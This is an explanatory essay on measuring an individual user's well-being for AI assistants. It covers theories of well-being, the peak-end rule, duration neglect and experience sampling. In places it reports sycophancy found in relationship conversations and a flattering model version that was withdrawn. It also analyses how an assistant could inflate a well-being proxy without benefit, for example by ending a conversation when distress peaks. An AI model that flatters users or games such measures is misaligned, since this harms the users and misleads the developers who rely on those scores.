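# Choosing measurable proxies for an individual user's well-being

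## What a well-being proxy is and what it must do

A well-being proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a person's well-being, which nobody can observe directly. Economists have long used national income as a proxy for the well-being of whole countries. The developer of an AI assistant needs a proxy to find out whether the assistant benefits an individual user.

Suppose a user turns to an assistant every evening for help with a failing relationship. She describes the day's quarrel, asks what her partner meant by it, and usually ends the conversation calmer than she began it. After three months, the developer wants to know whether the assistant has helped her. Her calm is some evidence that it has, but it may also have kept her from a talk she needed to have with her partner. If she leaves her partner, her mood may fall for weeks, yet a year later she may be glad she left. Whether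 the couple stays together does not show whether the assistant helped her either, since repairing the relationship and ending it can both be good outcomes.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should offer a mode optimised for long-term well-being, and discusses a case much like this one. A user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, and people who rate single answers will tend to like it. Over weeks, though, the answers can delay honest self-assessment, and ratings of single answers don't measure that harm. Assistants are also prone to sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement or flattery, when they discuss relationships. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported that an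 automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude's guidance conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it measures success less by time spent or clicks than by whether users leave "having done what you came for". It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. Its examples are mostly tasks with a recognisable end, such as preparing for a hard conversation with a boss or making sense of lab results. For the question "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT should help the user think rather than give an answer. This is a rule for how ChatGPT should behave, and it gives OpenAI no way to find out whether the thinking went well.

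Both parts of the measure fail for the evening user. She comes for reassurance and gets it, so every session counts as a success. She returns daily because the relationship is still failing, and she might stop returning if the help worked. Other evidence also suggests that frequent return is a poor measure of benefit. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI tried several versions of a model on different groups of users. The version that users preferred, and came back to most, was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days of release. The article also describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Distress may cause heavy use as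 easily as heavy use causes distress, so the finding does not show that ChatGPT caused the poor outcomes, but a developer cannot take frequent return as a sign that a user is doing well. OpenAI conceded part of this in its August statement, which said it was working to measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment", but did not specify what to ask the user, or when.

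### Three accounts of well-being

What a well-being proxy must do depends on what well-being is. Philosophers use the word for what is ultimately good for a person, not what is useful as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division of theories into three families.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham valued an experience by its duration and intensity, which suggests recording how a person feels at many moments and adding up the results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the sum over an episode total utility. A hedonist will therefore prefer experienced affect, which is how good or bad a person feels at the time, as reported at or near that time. Remembered experience is only second-hand evidence of what the person felt. The best-known objection is Robert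 Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, none of them real. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not merely seem to do them. An assistant that kept the evening user content with a false picture of her partner would raise the same worry on a small scale.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she actually gets what she wants, not just feels that she does. Economists took to this view partly because they can observe choices more easily than pleasures. On its simplest version, the natural proxy would be the user's own choices and ratings. Derek Parfit challenged that version with the example of a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. Someone addicted to it could fulfil a great many desires without improving her life. Later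 versions count only desires about one's life as a whole, or those one would have if fully informed. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), a briefing from a research group that looks for effective ways to raise well-being, links the whole-life version to life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how her life is going. The informed version points instead to stated regret and to retrospective endorsement, a later report of being glad about a choice or a piece of advice, because people usually know more when they look back than they did when they chose. A person can also become more satisfied simply by wanting less, a weakness that matters for an assistant that talks to someone every night.

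Objective list theories hold that some things, usually including friendship, knowledge and health, make a life better even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. This view fits flourishing scales, which are questionnaires that score several parts of a life separately. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) adopts the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's scheme as a standard for judging AI systems. The scheme has six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, sense of purpose, character, relationships with other people, and financial security. Critics find such lists élitist because someone other than the user has decided what is good for her. One reply is to count a listed good only when she also enjoys or wants it. Questionnaires also fit the theory less closely than they seem to, because they record whether the user believes she has close friends, not whether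 she does.

The choice of account often makes little practical difference because, as the Happier Lives Institute points out, a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on all of them. But the accounts can sometimes give very different results. Income, for example, is more strongly related to life satisfaction than to momentary feeling. *Measuring Subjective Well-being for Public Policy* (Dolan, Layard and Metcalfe, 2011) cites a study that applied all three accounts to the same British individuals and found dramatic differences between the accounts for parents, long-distance commuters and graduates. A developer who doesn't want to choose one account can at least record proxies from more than one and see where they differ.

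### Five candidates

Survey researchers distinguish questions about experience, which concern feelings at a particular time, from questions about evaluation, which call for a considered judgement of life or some part of it. *The measurement of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2019) defines both. Regret and endorsement fit neither category because they concern a single choice or piece of advice. The wordings below are typical, and the frequencies are rough practical limits.

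| Candidate | Question asked | Period covered | How often one can ask | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced affect | How good or bad do you feel right now? Or: how did you feel in each episode of yesterday? | A moment, or one day | Several times a day; once a day for yesterday's episodes | Meaning and achievement; discomfort that pays off later |
| Remembered experience | Looking back, how good or bad was it? | One past episode, from a conversation to a holiday | Once or twice after each episode | Feelings that left no trace in memory |
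| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life as a whole? | Life at present, as the person judges it | Every few weeks | Reasons for a change; effects too small to shift a verdict on a whole life |
| Flourishing scale | Separate ratings of mood, health, meaning, relationships and other parts of life | Usually life at present | Monthly or less often | Goods that are not on the list; how much each part matters to this person |
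| Stated regret or retrospective endorsement | Do you wish you had chosen otherwise? Are you glad the assistant said that? | One choice or piece of advice | A few times per choice, after a delay | Everything unconnected with the choice; what the alternative would have brought |

None of these measures is both quick and broad. *Optimising for Flourishing* runs into this problem after adopting the six domains, and calls for proxy indicators of flourishing that developers can track in real time. Such an indicator would be a proxy for a questionnaire score that is itself a proxy for well-being, so somebody would have to check how well the indicator tracks the score and how well the score tracks well-being.

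### Evaluating, adapting and training

How much the slowness matters depends on how developers use the answers. To evaluate an assistant, developers ask whether it leaves its users better off than an alternative does. They can average thousands of answers, which cancels much of the random error, and they can wait months for a long questionnaire. Anderson and colleagues suggest established instruments for such studies, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler (covering positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment), along with outcomes specific to the decision in question.

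A proxy must do more when it is used to adapt an assistant to one user. The developer changes how the assistant treats this user based on her answers, perhaps by having it challenge her more and reassure her less. Averaging in other people's answers cannot remove the noise in hers, and her answers must arrive soon enough to guide the next change.

In training, developers adjust the model so that replies which earned high scores become more likely. They need many scores and a way to connect each one to the replies behind it. If the evening user reports regret after ninety conversations, nothing in her report shows which replies contributed to it. This is called the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is a score for each reply based on behaviour that psychologists link to well-being,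 such as inviting the user to consider the other person's perspective, though someone must first show that the behaviour predicts outcomes that matter. The second comes from a separate model trained to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how things will turn out. The third uses outcomes gathered over time to favour whole conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity. Anderson and colleagues would use follow-up questions for evaluation first, and for training only after validation. This order is sensible because a weak proxy does the most damage in training, where the model's behaviour shifts towards whatever raises the score.

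Once developers train or adjust an assistant to raise a proxy, that proxy becomes a target. Two other kinds of measure protect the user against a badly chosen target. A guardrail is a measure that must not fall below a set level while the target rises. Developers hide a held-out measure from the assistant and never reward the assistant on it, so they can use it to check whether the target still tracks well-being. Dolan and colleagues similarly recommended different questions for different purposes in government statistics, with a handful of general questions for monitoring national progress and much more detailed ones, including satisfaction with particular services, for appraising policies.

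### Six criteria

Dolan and Peasgood (2008), in *Measuring well‐being for public policy*, proposed that governments ask whether a measure captures the right concept, measures it validly, and gives results that policy makers can readily use. To be useful to an assistant serving a single user, a measure must meet several separate demands.

- Validity: whether higher scores go with higher well-being, on the account that the developer has adopted. Five stars for every conversation may be an accurate report on the conversations and say nothing about the user's life.
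- Detectable change in one person: whether a real improvement or decline stands out from the error in her answers.
- Delay: the time between what the assistant did and an answer that reflects it. Relief may come within minutes. Regret about staying in a relationship may take a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.
- Burden on the user: the time, effort and privacy that answering costs her. Burden can also bias the results, since people who stop answering may differ from those who continue. Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, asked 252 people how far they were fulfilling their main desires and invited them back two weeks later. Of these, 188 returned, and those who stayed away had given slightly higher ratings the first time.
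- Attribution to the AI: whether a change in the score comes from the assistant and not from her partner, her job or the season. This normally takes a comparison, either with other users or with the same user under different treatment.
- Resistance to being raised without benefit: how hard it is to push the score up while her life stays as it was. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target, is the reason for this criterion.

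Later outcomes do badly on several of these criteria, and Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection that such outcomes are too noisy and intrusive to serve as training targets. They argue that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits, so a small set of opt-in follow-ups would be an improvement. This is a sound criticism of engagement metrics, but it does not show that a sparse and noisy follow-up would make a good target. That has to be assessed separately for each candidate.

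### Ranking many people and following one

A measure can have an excellent record in surveys and still fail the criterion of detectable change. In three further online samples of 303 to 504 adults each, Margolis and colleagues compared measures of five types of well-being, including pleasant feeling, life satisfaction and desire fulfilment. After correction for measurement error, the correlations between types ran from 0.50 to 0.79. The highest, between feeling and life satisfaction, may be close enough for comparing large groups, but more than a third of the variation in life satisfaction still has no linear relation to feeling (0.79 squared is 0.62), even after that correction. The paper's examples include a monk who is wholly satisfied with an unpleasant life and a beloved creative genius who is painfully dissatisfied with hers.

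These correlations also come from comparing different people, so they do not establish that one person's life satisfaction rises when her mood does. In the weeks after a break-up, the two could easily move in opposite directions.

The size of the changes also affects how well a question measures them. In an invented example, users' true life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, and the random error in a single answer has a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so true differences make up 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the variance in answers across users, and the question ranks them well. If one user answers the same question every month, with the same wording and scale, and her true satisfaction varies with a standard deviation of half a point, real change makes up 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 20%, of the variance in her answers. That percentage is the question's within-person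 reliability.

A high correlation between repeated measurements is a common sign of quality, but it can mislead for the same reason. In the two-week study, average ratings of desire fulfilment on the two occasions correlated at 0.78, so people largely kept their rank relative to one another. A question on which everyone kept exactly the same score for life would have a correlation of 1, yet it would be useless for tracking changes in the evening user's well-being.

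Some measurement errors that distort comparisons between users don't matter when tracking one user over time. Margolis and colleagues found that people who tend to present themselves favourably also report higher well-being, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.49 for four of the five types of well-being. If a user always rates her well-being one point too high, comparisons with other users will be distorted, but her own trend will be unaffected. Her trend becomes unreliable if the way she answers changes, for instance because she has grown fond of the assistant and wants to make it look good.

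## Lived experience against memory: which one to count

Suppose the evening user rates her distress during a conversation, then rates the whole conversation the next morning. The ratings may differ, because an hour of distress followed by ten calm minutes could leave her with a fairly good memory of the evening. An assistant rewarded for making her memory of the evening more favorable could make the evening itself worse. Psychologists have studied this kind of disagreement since the early 1990s, mostly with short episodes of pain and discomfort, and they still dispute how far the results apply to ordinary life.

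### Five kinds of utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) supplied most of the vocabulary for the dispute. For Bentham, utility meant pleasure and pain. Economists later used the word for the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which the paper calls decision utility. They argued that feelings can't be measured and don't need to be, since rational people will choose whatever they enjoy most. Kahneman and his co-authors rejected both arguments and distinguished four further kinds of utility, all of which concern feeling.

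| Kind | Meaning | In the evening user's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instant utility | How good or bad one moment feels | Her distress ten minutes into a conversation |
| Total utility | Instant utility added up over an episode | Her distress over the whole evening, counting how long each level lasted |
| Remembered utility | An overall judgement of a past episode | Her answer the next morning to "How was last night's conversation?" |
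| Predicted utility | A belief about how a future episode will feel | How miserable she expects to be after a break-up |
| Decision utility | The weight of an outcome in her choices | How readily she opens the assistant again tonight |

Their opening example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The right one works normally. The left one shocks him whenever he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility for him even though his experience of using them is very different. An economist who watched only his choices would never learn about the shock, and neither would a researcher who sent him a questionnaire the next day.

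People with normal memories also misjudge their own feelings, including future ones. Kahneman and colleagues describe two experiments in which people repeatedly ate a food such as ice cream, or listened to music, over a week and failed to predict how their enjoyment would change. The paper suggests that people often judge a lasting state by the transition into it. When asked about life as a paraplegic, they imagine the tragedy of becoming one and overlook the years of adjustment that follow. The evening user could make the same mistake about a break-up by imagining the day she leaves rather than the year after it. Her forecast is therefore a poor substitute for asking her again a year later.

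### Adding up the moments

Total utility is the only one of the five that nobody reports directly. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin derived a method for calculating it from assumptions about what makes one episode better than another. They start with a utility profile, which records instant utility at every point in an episode, and assume the following.

- Adding a neutral period, one that feels neither good nor bad, leaves total utility unchanged.
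- Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers total utility.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has higher total utility raises the total for the whole episode, whatever comes before or after.

Given a technical condition on continuity, these assumptions hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

U = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, T is the length of the episode, and v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value zero. The formula includes v because ratings may show only order. A distress of 8 is worse than a distress of 4, but perhaps not twice as bad. If equal differences between ratings represent equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary and total utility is the area under the curve of u(t). In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would trace such a curve by continually recording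 a person's pleasure.

Under the formula, the order of good and bad moments makes no difference, because only the time spent at each level counts. The date makes no difference either, so an hour of distress next year weighs as much as an hour tonight. And adding an unpleasant moment can never improve an episode.

The paper applies the third assumption, that the parts of a day are independent, to feelings and not to activities. Activities are not independent, since whether a strenuous walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis. But if the tennis player is tired, her ratings during the walk will already be lower. This works as long as the ratings include everything that earlier and later events contribute to a moment, such as dread, relief and hope.

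The formula also requires a scale on which zero is neutral. Suppose a developer collects a mood rating every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10, on which 5 is neutral. A ten-minute conversation at a slightly unpleasant 4 produces two ratings and a sum of 8. A twenty-minute conversation at the same level produces a sum of 16, so prolonging an unpleasant conversation appears to double its value. Subtracting 5 from each rating gives sums of −2 and −4, so the longer conversation correctly scores lower.

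### What people remember of an episode

Kahneman and various colleagues found that people's overall judgements of a past episode usually lay close to the average of its most intense moment and its final one, a pattern now known as the peak-end rule. They also found duration neglect, meaning that an episode's length had little or no effect of its own on how people judged it afterwards. People therefore do not seem to judge a past episode by adding up its moments.

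Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman first tested this on people's own experiences with sixteen short film clips, half of them pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about 120 seconds, and each viewer saw half the clips in the short version and the others in the long version. Viewers moved a knob to show how they felt during each clip, then rated their overall pleasure or discomfort. The peak-end average correlated with the overall ratings at 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. With the peak-end average held constant, duration correlated with the overall ratings at 0.06 and −0.02. These correlations were calculated across clips within each viewer and then averaged, so they measure how well the rule predicts one person's ratings of different clips, not how well it ranks different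 people.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in a Toronto hospital, where patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy (a bowel examination with a flexible instrument). The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average (standard deviation 13). Patients' later ratings of total pain correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and at 0.03 with duration. An observer estimated the discomfort of another 53 patients, who gave no ratings during the procedure. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates predicted these patients' later judgements about as well (0.71), so the repeated questions had not created the pattern.

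*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomized trial of 682 patients that tested whether a better ending causes a better memory, which a correlation cannot show. For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This was mildly uncomfortable but less painful than what had come before, and the patients did not know which group they were in. Those who had the extension reported less pain in the last three minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated their total discomfort lower (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-centimetre line). The effect is probably real, but half a point is small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 2.5.

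The trial also tracked whether patients returned for another colonoscopy. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the others did, a difference that chance could explain. After adjustment for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and its findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 96%.

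In the best-known experiment, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. Half did the longer trial first. All the students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

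Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer one, though nobody trying to minimise pain would have done so. As the peak-end rule predicts, the preference was concentrated among the 21 students whose pain clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds. Seventeen of them chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, yet most said that the longer one had caused less discomfort overall. One of them compared the durations and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The researchers agreed and called the preference a mistake. Charles Schreiber and Kahneman later obtained a similar result with sound. People preferred to repeat ten seconds of unpleasant noise followed by four quieter but still unpleasant seconds, rather than the ten seconds alone.

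Kahneman and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that all these episodes were short, that the participants were passive, and that no episode mixed pleasant with unpleasant moments. A conversation with an assistant can last an hour and move from tears to laughter, and the user steers much of it. The results are a reason to expect errors in her memory of the conversation, but they don't show how large those errors would be.

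### The same distress under different measures

Carol Varey and Kahneman showed people invented series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, presented as reports made every five minutes by someone enduring an unpleasant experience such as loud drilling. Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though the extra five minutes of discomfort raise the total from 15 to 19.

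| Measure of discomfort | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 19 |
| Peak | 8 | 8 |
| End | 8 | 4 |
| Peak-end average | 8 | 6 |
| Average of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 |

The total rises from 15 to 19, so the longer episode is worse. The peak-end average falls from 8 to 6, so the longer episode will seem better in memory. The ordinary average also falls slightly. A developer who averages ratings collected during every conversation therefore avoids errors of memory but still ignores duration.

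Now suppose the evening user's distress rises from 2 to 5 to 8 as she describes a quarrel, and that she would feel fine as soon as the conversation ended. The assistant can either end it now or continue for five minutes with her distress at 4. An assistant that minimises total distress will stop, while one that minimises either the peak-end average or the ordinary average will continue. An assistant that tries to raise decision utility, measured by whether she comes back, will probably continue too, because people tend to repeat the episodes they remember more favourably.

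However, her distress may not end with the conversation. If she would have spent the next five minutes alone with her distress at 8, stopping gives a total of 2 + 5 + 8 + 8 = 23 and continuing gives 19, so continuing is now better on total distress too. The assistant will only get this right if the ratings cover the same period either way, such as the whole evening. If the ratings stop when the conversation does, an assistant can lower the recorded total by ending the conversation when she is most distressed.

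Over many evenings, the measures would reward different habits. Minimising total distress gives an assistant a reason to shorten long periods of mild unhappiness. The peak-end average does not, because two hours at a distress of 4 count the same as ten minutes. An assistant judged by it can score better by softening the worst moment and closing warmly, whether or not anything has improved. Total utility can also mislead if the record is short. An assistant judged on this month's feelings would have reason to steer a user away from a painful talk with her partner, even if the talk would spare her a bad year. The formula would count that year in full, but a developer with only a month of ratings doesn't have the data to include it.

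### How well the peak-end rule has held up

The later evidence supports duration neglect more clearly than the peak-end rule. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and later judgements (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). Duration had essentially no effect, but the average of the whole experience predicted later judgements about as well as the peak-end average did. In the randomized colonoscopy trial, patients' average pain correlated with their later ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the peak, 0.33 for the final minutes and 0.10 for duration.

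The peak, the end and the average of an experience tend to rise and fall together, so a high correlation between the peak-end average and people's later ratings does not show that they use only two moments. They may form a rough impression of the typical moment, with extra weight on a few that stand out. Duration would not affect that impression either.

Tully and Meyvis (2016), in *Questioning the End Effect*, reproduced results that fit the end effect but found evidence that other processes produced them, and concluded that an event does not get extra weight merely because it comes last. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to replicate a finding that people are less satisfied with a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one than with the first gift alone. In three experiments with 988 people aged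 2 to 97, they did not find the effect in any age group. Small gifts are very different from painful procedures, but the failed replication is a reason for caution about applying results about pain to pleasant conversations.

The evidence closest to the evening user's situation comes from everyday life. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared 131,575 reports that 1,889 people made during their normal routines with the same people's later judgements of the period. Peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence on those judgements. Its size depended on whether the later question was global or more specific, and on whether the researchers defined the peak and the end as single moments, days or weeks.

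### How the question changes the answer

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, argued that people who ignore duration when rating an experience may be giving a sensible answer to the question. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, she probably wants to know whether to go. Answering "wonderful" because you had two weeks of slightly better than average days would mislead her, since she will decide for herself how long to stay. Asking for "total pain" doesn't solve this, because few people are used to adding up pain, just as few could report the total windiness of a morning. People also tend to judge an experience against others of its kind. They compare a commute with other commutes, not with a drive across the country, which removes much of the difference in length before they give a rating.

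Ariely and Loewenstein also showed that preferring a longer unpleasant episode does not prove duration neglect. Someone might add up all the discomfort and then add the final change, because she cares whether things are getting better or worse. She would score 2-5-8 at 15 + 3 = 18 and 2-5-8-4 at 19 − 4 = 15, so she would prefer the longer episode even though she counted every minute.

Four experiments tested the effect of the question by playing students 27 unpleasant sounds that varied in loudness and lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. Each experiment used a different kind of response. The weights below are standardized regression coefficients, which show how strongly each feature predicted the responses with the others held constant.

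| What students did after each sound | Weight of peak | Weight of end | Weight of duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated how annoying it was | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Rated it against a familiar standard sound | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chose between it and the standard sound | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Students gave duration little weight only when they rated each sound by itself. Apps usually ask for feedback the same way, with a question such as "How was this conversation?" A developer who wants duration to count could ask the user to compare the conversation with a familiar one. In 1997, Kahneman and colleagues suggested asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then combining the two answers. Neither method recovers moments the user has forgotten, but both interrupt her less than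 asking every few minutes would.

Kahneman had planned to reply to Ariely and Loewenstein, but the three wrote a comment together instead. In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000), they agree that people often neglect duration unless something draws their attention to it, and that in some cases, such as labour pain or commuting, duration may be what people remember best. Kahneman wrote that the discussion had changed his emphasis: "The issue of attention certainly looms larger for me than it did before."

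Kahneman continued to disagree with Ariely and Loewenstein about which experiments resemble ordinary life. He objected that participants who hear many sounds of different lengths infer that length matters, whereas people normally judge events one at a time. Ariely and Loewenstein replied that people constantly make choices knowing well how long each option will last, such as which route to take home. They argued that duration neglect leads to bad choices only when a person doesn't know how long the next episode will last, can't control its length, and has had past episodes whose lengths predict future ones. They thought this combination was rare.

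By their test, the evening user should be fairly safe because she can close the app whenever she likes, but that protects her little if she doesn't notice that ten minutes have become an hour. An open-ended conversation has no stated length, and experiments with sounds lasting a few seconds can't establish whether users notice how long they have spent in one.

### Which judgement should have authority

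The case for counting experience is clearest when one episode is the same as another except for an added unpleasant part. Kahneman and colleagues report that when people choose between explicit descriptions of a short and a long trial, they almost always pick the short one. Someone who sees both descriptions knows more than someone relying on an impression of each trial. One can prefer the moment-by-moment record in such a case without holding a hedonist theory of well-being, since most people would make the same choice if they saw the record.

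One argument for counting memory is that a bad memory can hurt for years, while the extra half-minute in cold water is soon over. The total-utility framework can account for this, because remembering is itself an experience. One of the paper's examples of an extended outcome is a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling afterwards. Memory then counts in proportion to the time people spend remembering. If an assistant adds ten minutes at a distress of 3, it adds 30 points to the user's total distress. To offset that, a better memory would have to reduce the user's distress by, say, half a point over 60 minutes of later reflection. Few people spend that long thinking about a cold-water trial, but many spend much longer thinking about a break-up.

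Another argument is that remembered utility guides choice, because people can learn from an experience only through what they retain of it. In the colonoscopy trial, 45% of the patients who ranked the procedure as the worst on a list of unpleasant experiences later returned for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. Since colonoscopy can detect cancer, a better memory might well be worth an extra minute of discomfort. Doctors therefore have good reason to care about the memory's effects, but that doesn't make it an accurate measure of the discomfort. A misleadingly good memory can also do harm, for example by bringing the evening user back to conversations that do not help her.

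The argument from meaning is harder to answer. Ariely and colleagues agreed that the most important feature of many experiences may be whatever gave them meaning. Their examples are the trip on which someone proposed to his wife and the colonoscopy that found a polyp. Ratings made every few minutes would record the nerves and the discomfort, but not why the day mattered. More frequent ratings would not help, because the objection is that feelings are not all that counts. Kahneman and his co-authors had accepted a similar limit in 1997. They wrote that they were not endorsing Bentham's view of pleasure and pain, and that their analysis applied only where a separate value judgement makes experienced utility a relevant criterion. They added that this was certainly true of some human outcomes, but not all.

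A related disagreement is about whether the order of events matters. Most people would rather have four dental treatments with pain levels of 5, 4, 3 and 2 than the same treatments in reverse, although both add up to 14. If improvement is good in itself, the third assumption behind the formula is false, because the value of one part depends on what came before. A defender of the formula can reply that improvement brings hope and relief, which the ratings already include. The two sides therefore disagree about whether improvement has any value beyond those feelings.

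People's judgements about endings can also be hard to defend. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* reports three studies in which people judged descriptions of whole lives. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one that continued for some mildly pleasant years. Anyone who acted on that rating would turn down pleasant years to improve the average. The participants weren't remembering their own lives, but they neglected duration much as people do when they remember their own experiences.

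Kahneman and colleagues concluded that their results weaken the argument that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them. They still saw good reasons not to interfere, namely the value of freedom and the danger that people will abuse the power to coerce. Those reasons also apply to developers, whom these findings could tempt to overrule users for their own good.

An assistant can often avoid overruling the user by showing her both records. If she remembers last night's conversation as helpful but rated most of it as distressing at the time, the assistant can show her the ratings alongside her later judgement and ask what explains the difference. If she says only that it ended well, the ratings are the better guide to how the conversation went. If she says it made her see something she had been avoiding, she has given a reason for her judgement that the ratings could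 not have captured. The assistant can ask her separately, months later, whether she still endorses that judgement.

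## Sampling one person's feelings through the day

An assistant can show the evening user how she felt last night only if she recorded it at the time or soon afterwards. Researchers mostly collect such records in two ways. In experience sampling, they ask a person several times a day how she feels at that moment. In day reconstruction, they have her divide the previous day into episodes and rate her feelings in each. Either method can cover the hours a user spends away from the assistant, which a rating of the conversation leaves out.

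### Prompts during the day

Experience sampling is older than the smartphone. *SEMA3*, a paper on a survey app, mentions an early study in which nine adults reported their feelings about once an hour for 30 days. Today the questions usually appear on a phone, and the researcher has to decide when the person should answer them. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment*, which uses another common name for the method, distinguishes time-based from event-based schedules. On a time-based schedule, the phone shows the questions at fixed times, such as nine every evening, or at random times within set windows. On an event-based schedule, the person answers whenever a specific event happens, such as smoking a cigarette.

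Fixed times for asking the user how she feels are easy to remember, but they sample the same parts of her routine every day, and she can predict them. Random times reduce both problems. Asking for a rating at the end of each conversation with an assistant is event-based sampling, and it collects no data about the rest of the day.

Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments*, describe a random schedule in enough detail to copy. Their participants, 90 Americans aged 50 or older, used their own phones for a week and chose when the first and last prompts of the day could arrive. The software sent six prompts a day. It divided the chosen window by six and set each gap at random to between 0.75 and 1.10 times the result. For someone who chose 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., one-sixth of the window is two hours, so each prompt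 came 90 to 132 minutes after the last. Participants had eight minutes to start answering, with a reminder after four. The short limit matters because people who can answer hours later will pick their own moment and answer from memory.

The wording of the question also affects how much people rely on memory. Asking about "right now" measures current experience, while asking about the time "since the last survey" covers the whole interval but reintroduces some recall errors. Schneider and colleagues asked how happy people had been feeling "before the prompt", which should keep annoyance at the interruption out of the answer. They used a slider from 0 to 100 and asked about sadness separately.

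A single question running from bad to good would be quicker, but it would lose information. Siepe, Haslbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing openESM*, pooled 39 open datasets covering 8,456 people and 529,203 moments. Within the same person, positive and negative feeling correlated at −0.49 on average, ranging from −0.75 to 0.26 across datasets. So when the evening user feels happier, she will usually feel less distressed too, but a conversation could leave her both warmer towards her partner and more anxious.

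A user who gets six prompts a day gets 42 a week. If she spends one hour of an eleven-hour day with the assistant, only about four of the 42 will arrive during a session. A developer who wants to know more about the sessions can add prompts during them, but should analyse the added prompts separately or give them less weight. Otherwise the sessions will count for more than their share of her day.

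### Reconstructing yesterday

In *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (2004), Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues introduced day reconstruction as a cheaper approximation to experience sampling, which they called the gold standard. Participants complete a questionnaire in a fixed order.

1. She answers questions about herself and her general satisfaction.
2. She writes a short diary of yesterday as a series of scenes in a film. She gives each episode a name, such as "lunch with B", and notes roughly when it began and ended. A change of place, activity or company usually marks a new episode.
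3. For each episode, she reports what she was doing, where she was and whom she was with, and rates twelve feelings from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much).
4. She answers questions about her job and other personal details.

The diary is meant to bring back specific memories before she rates any feeling. She does not have to hand it in, so she can write it for herself.

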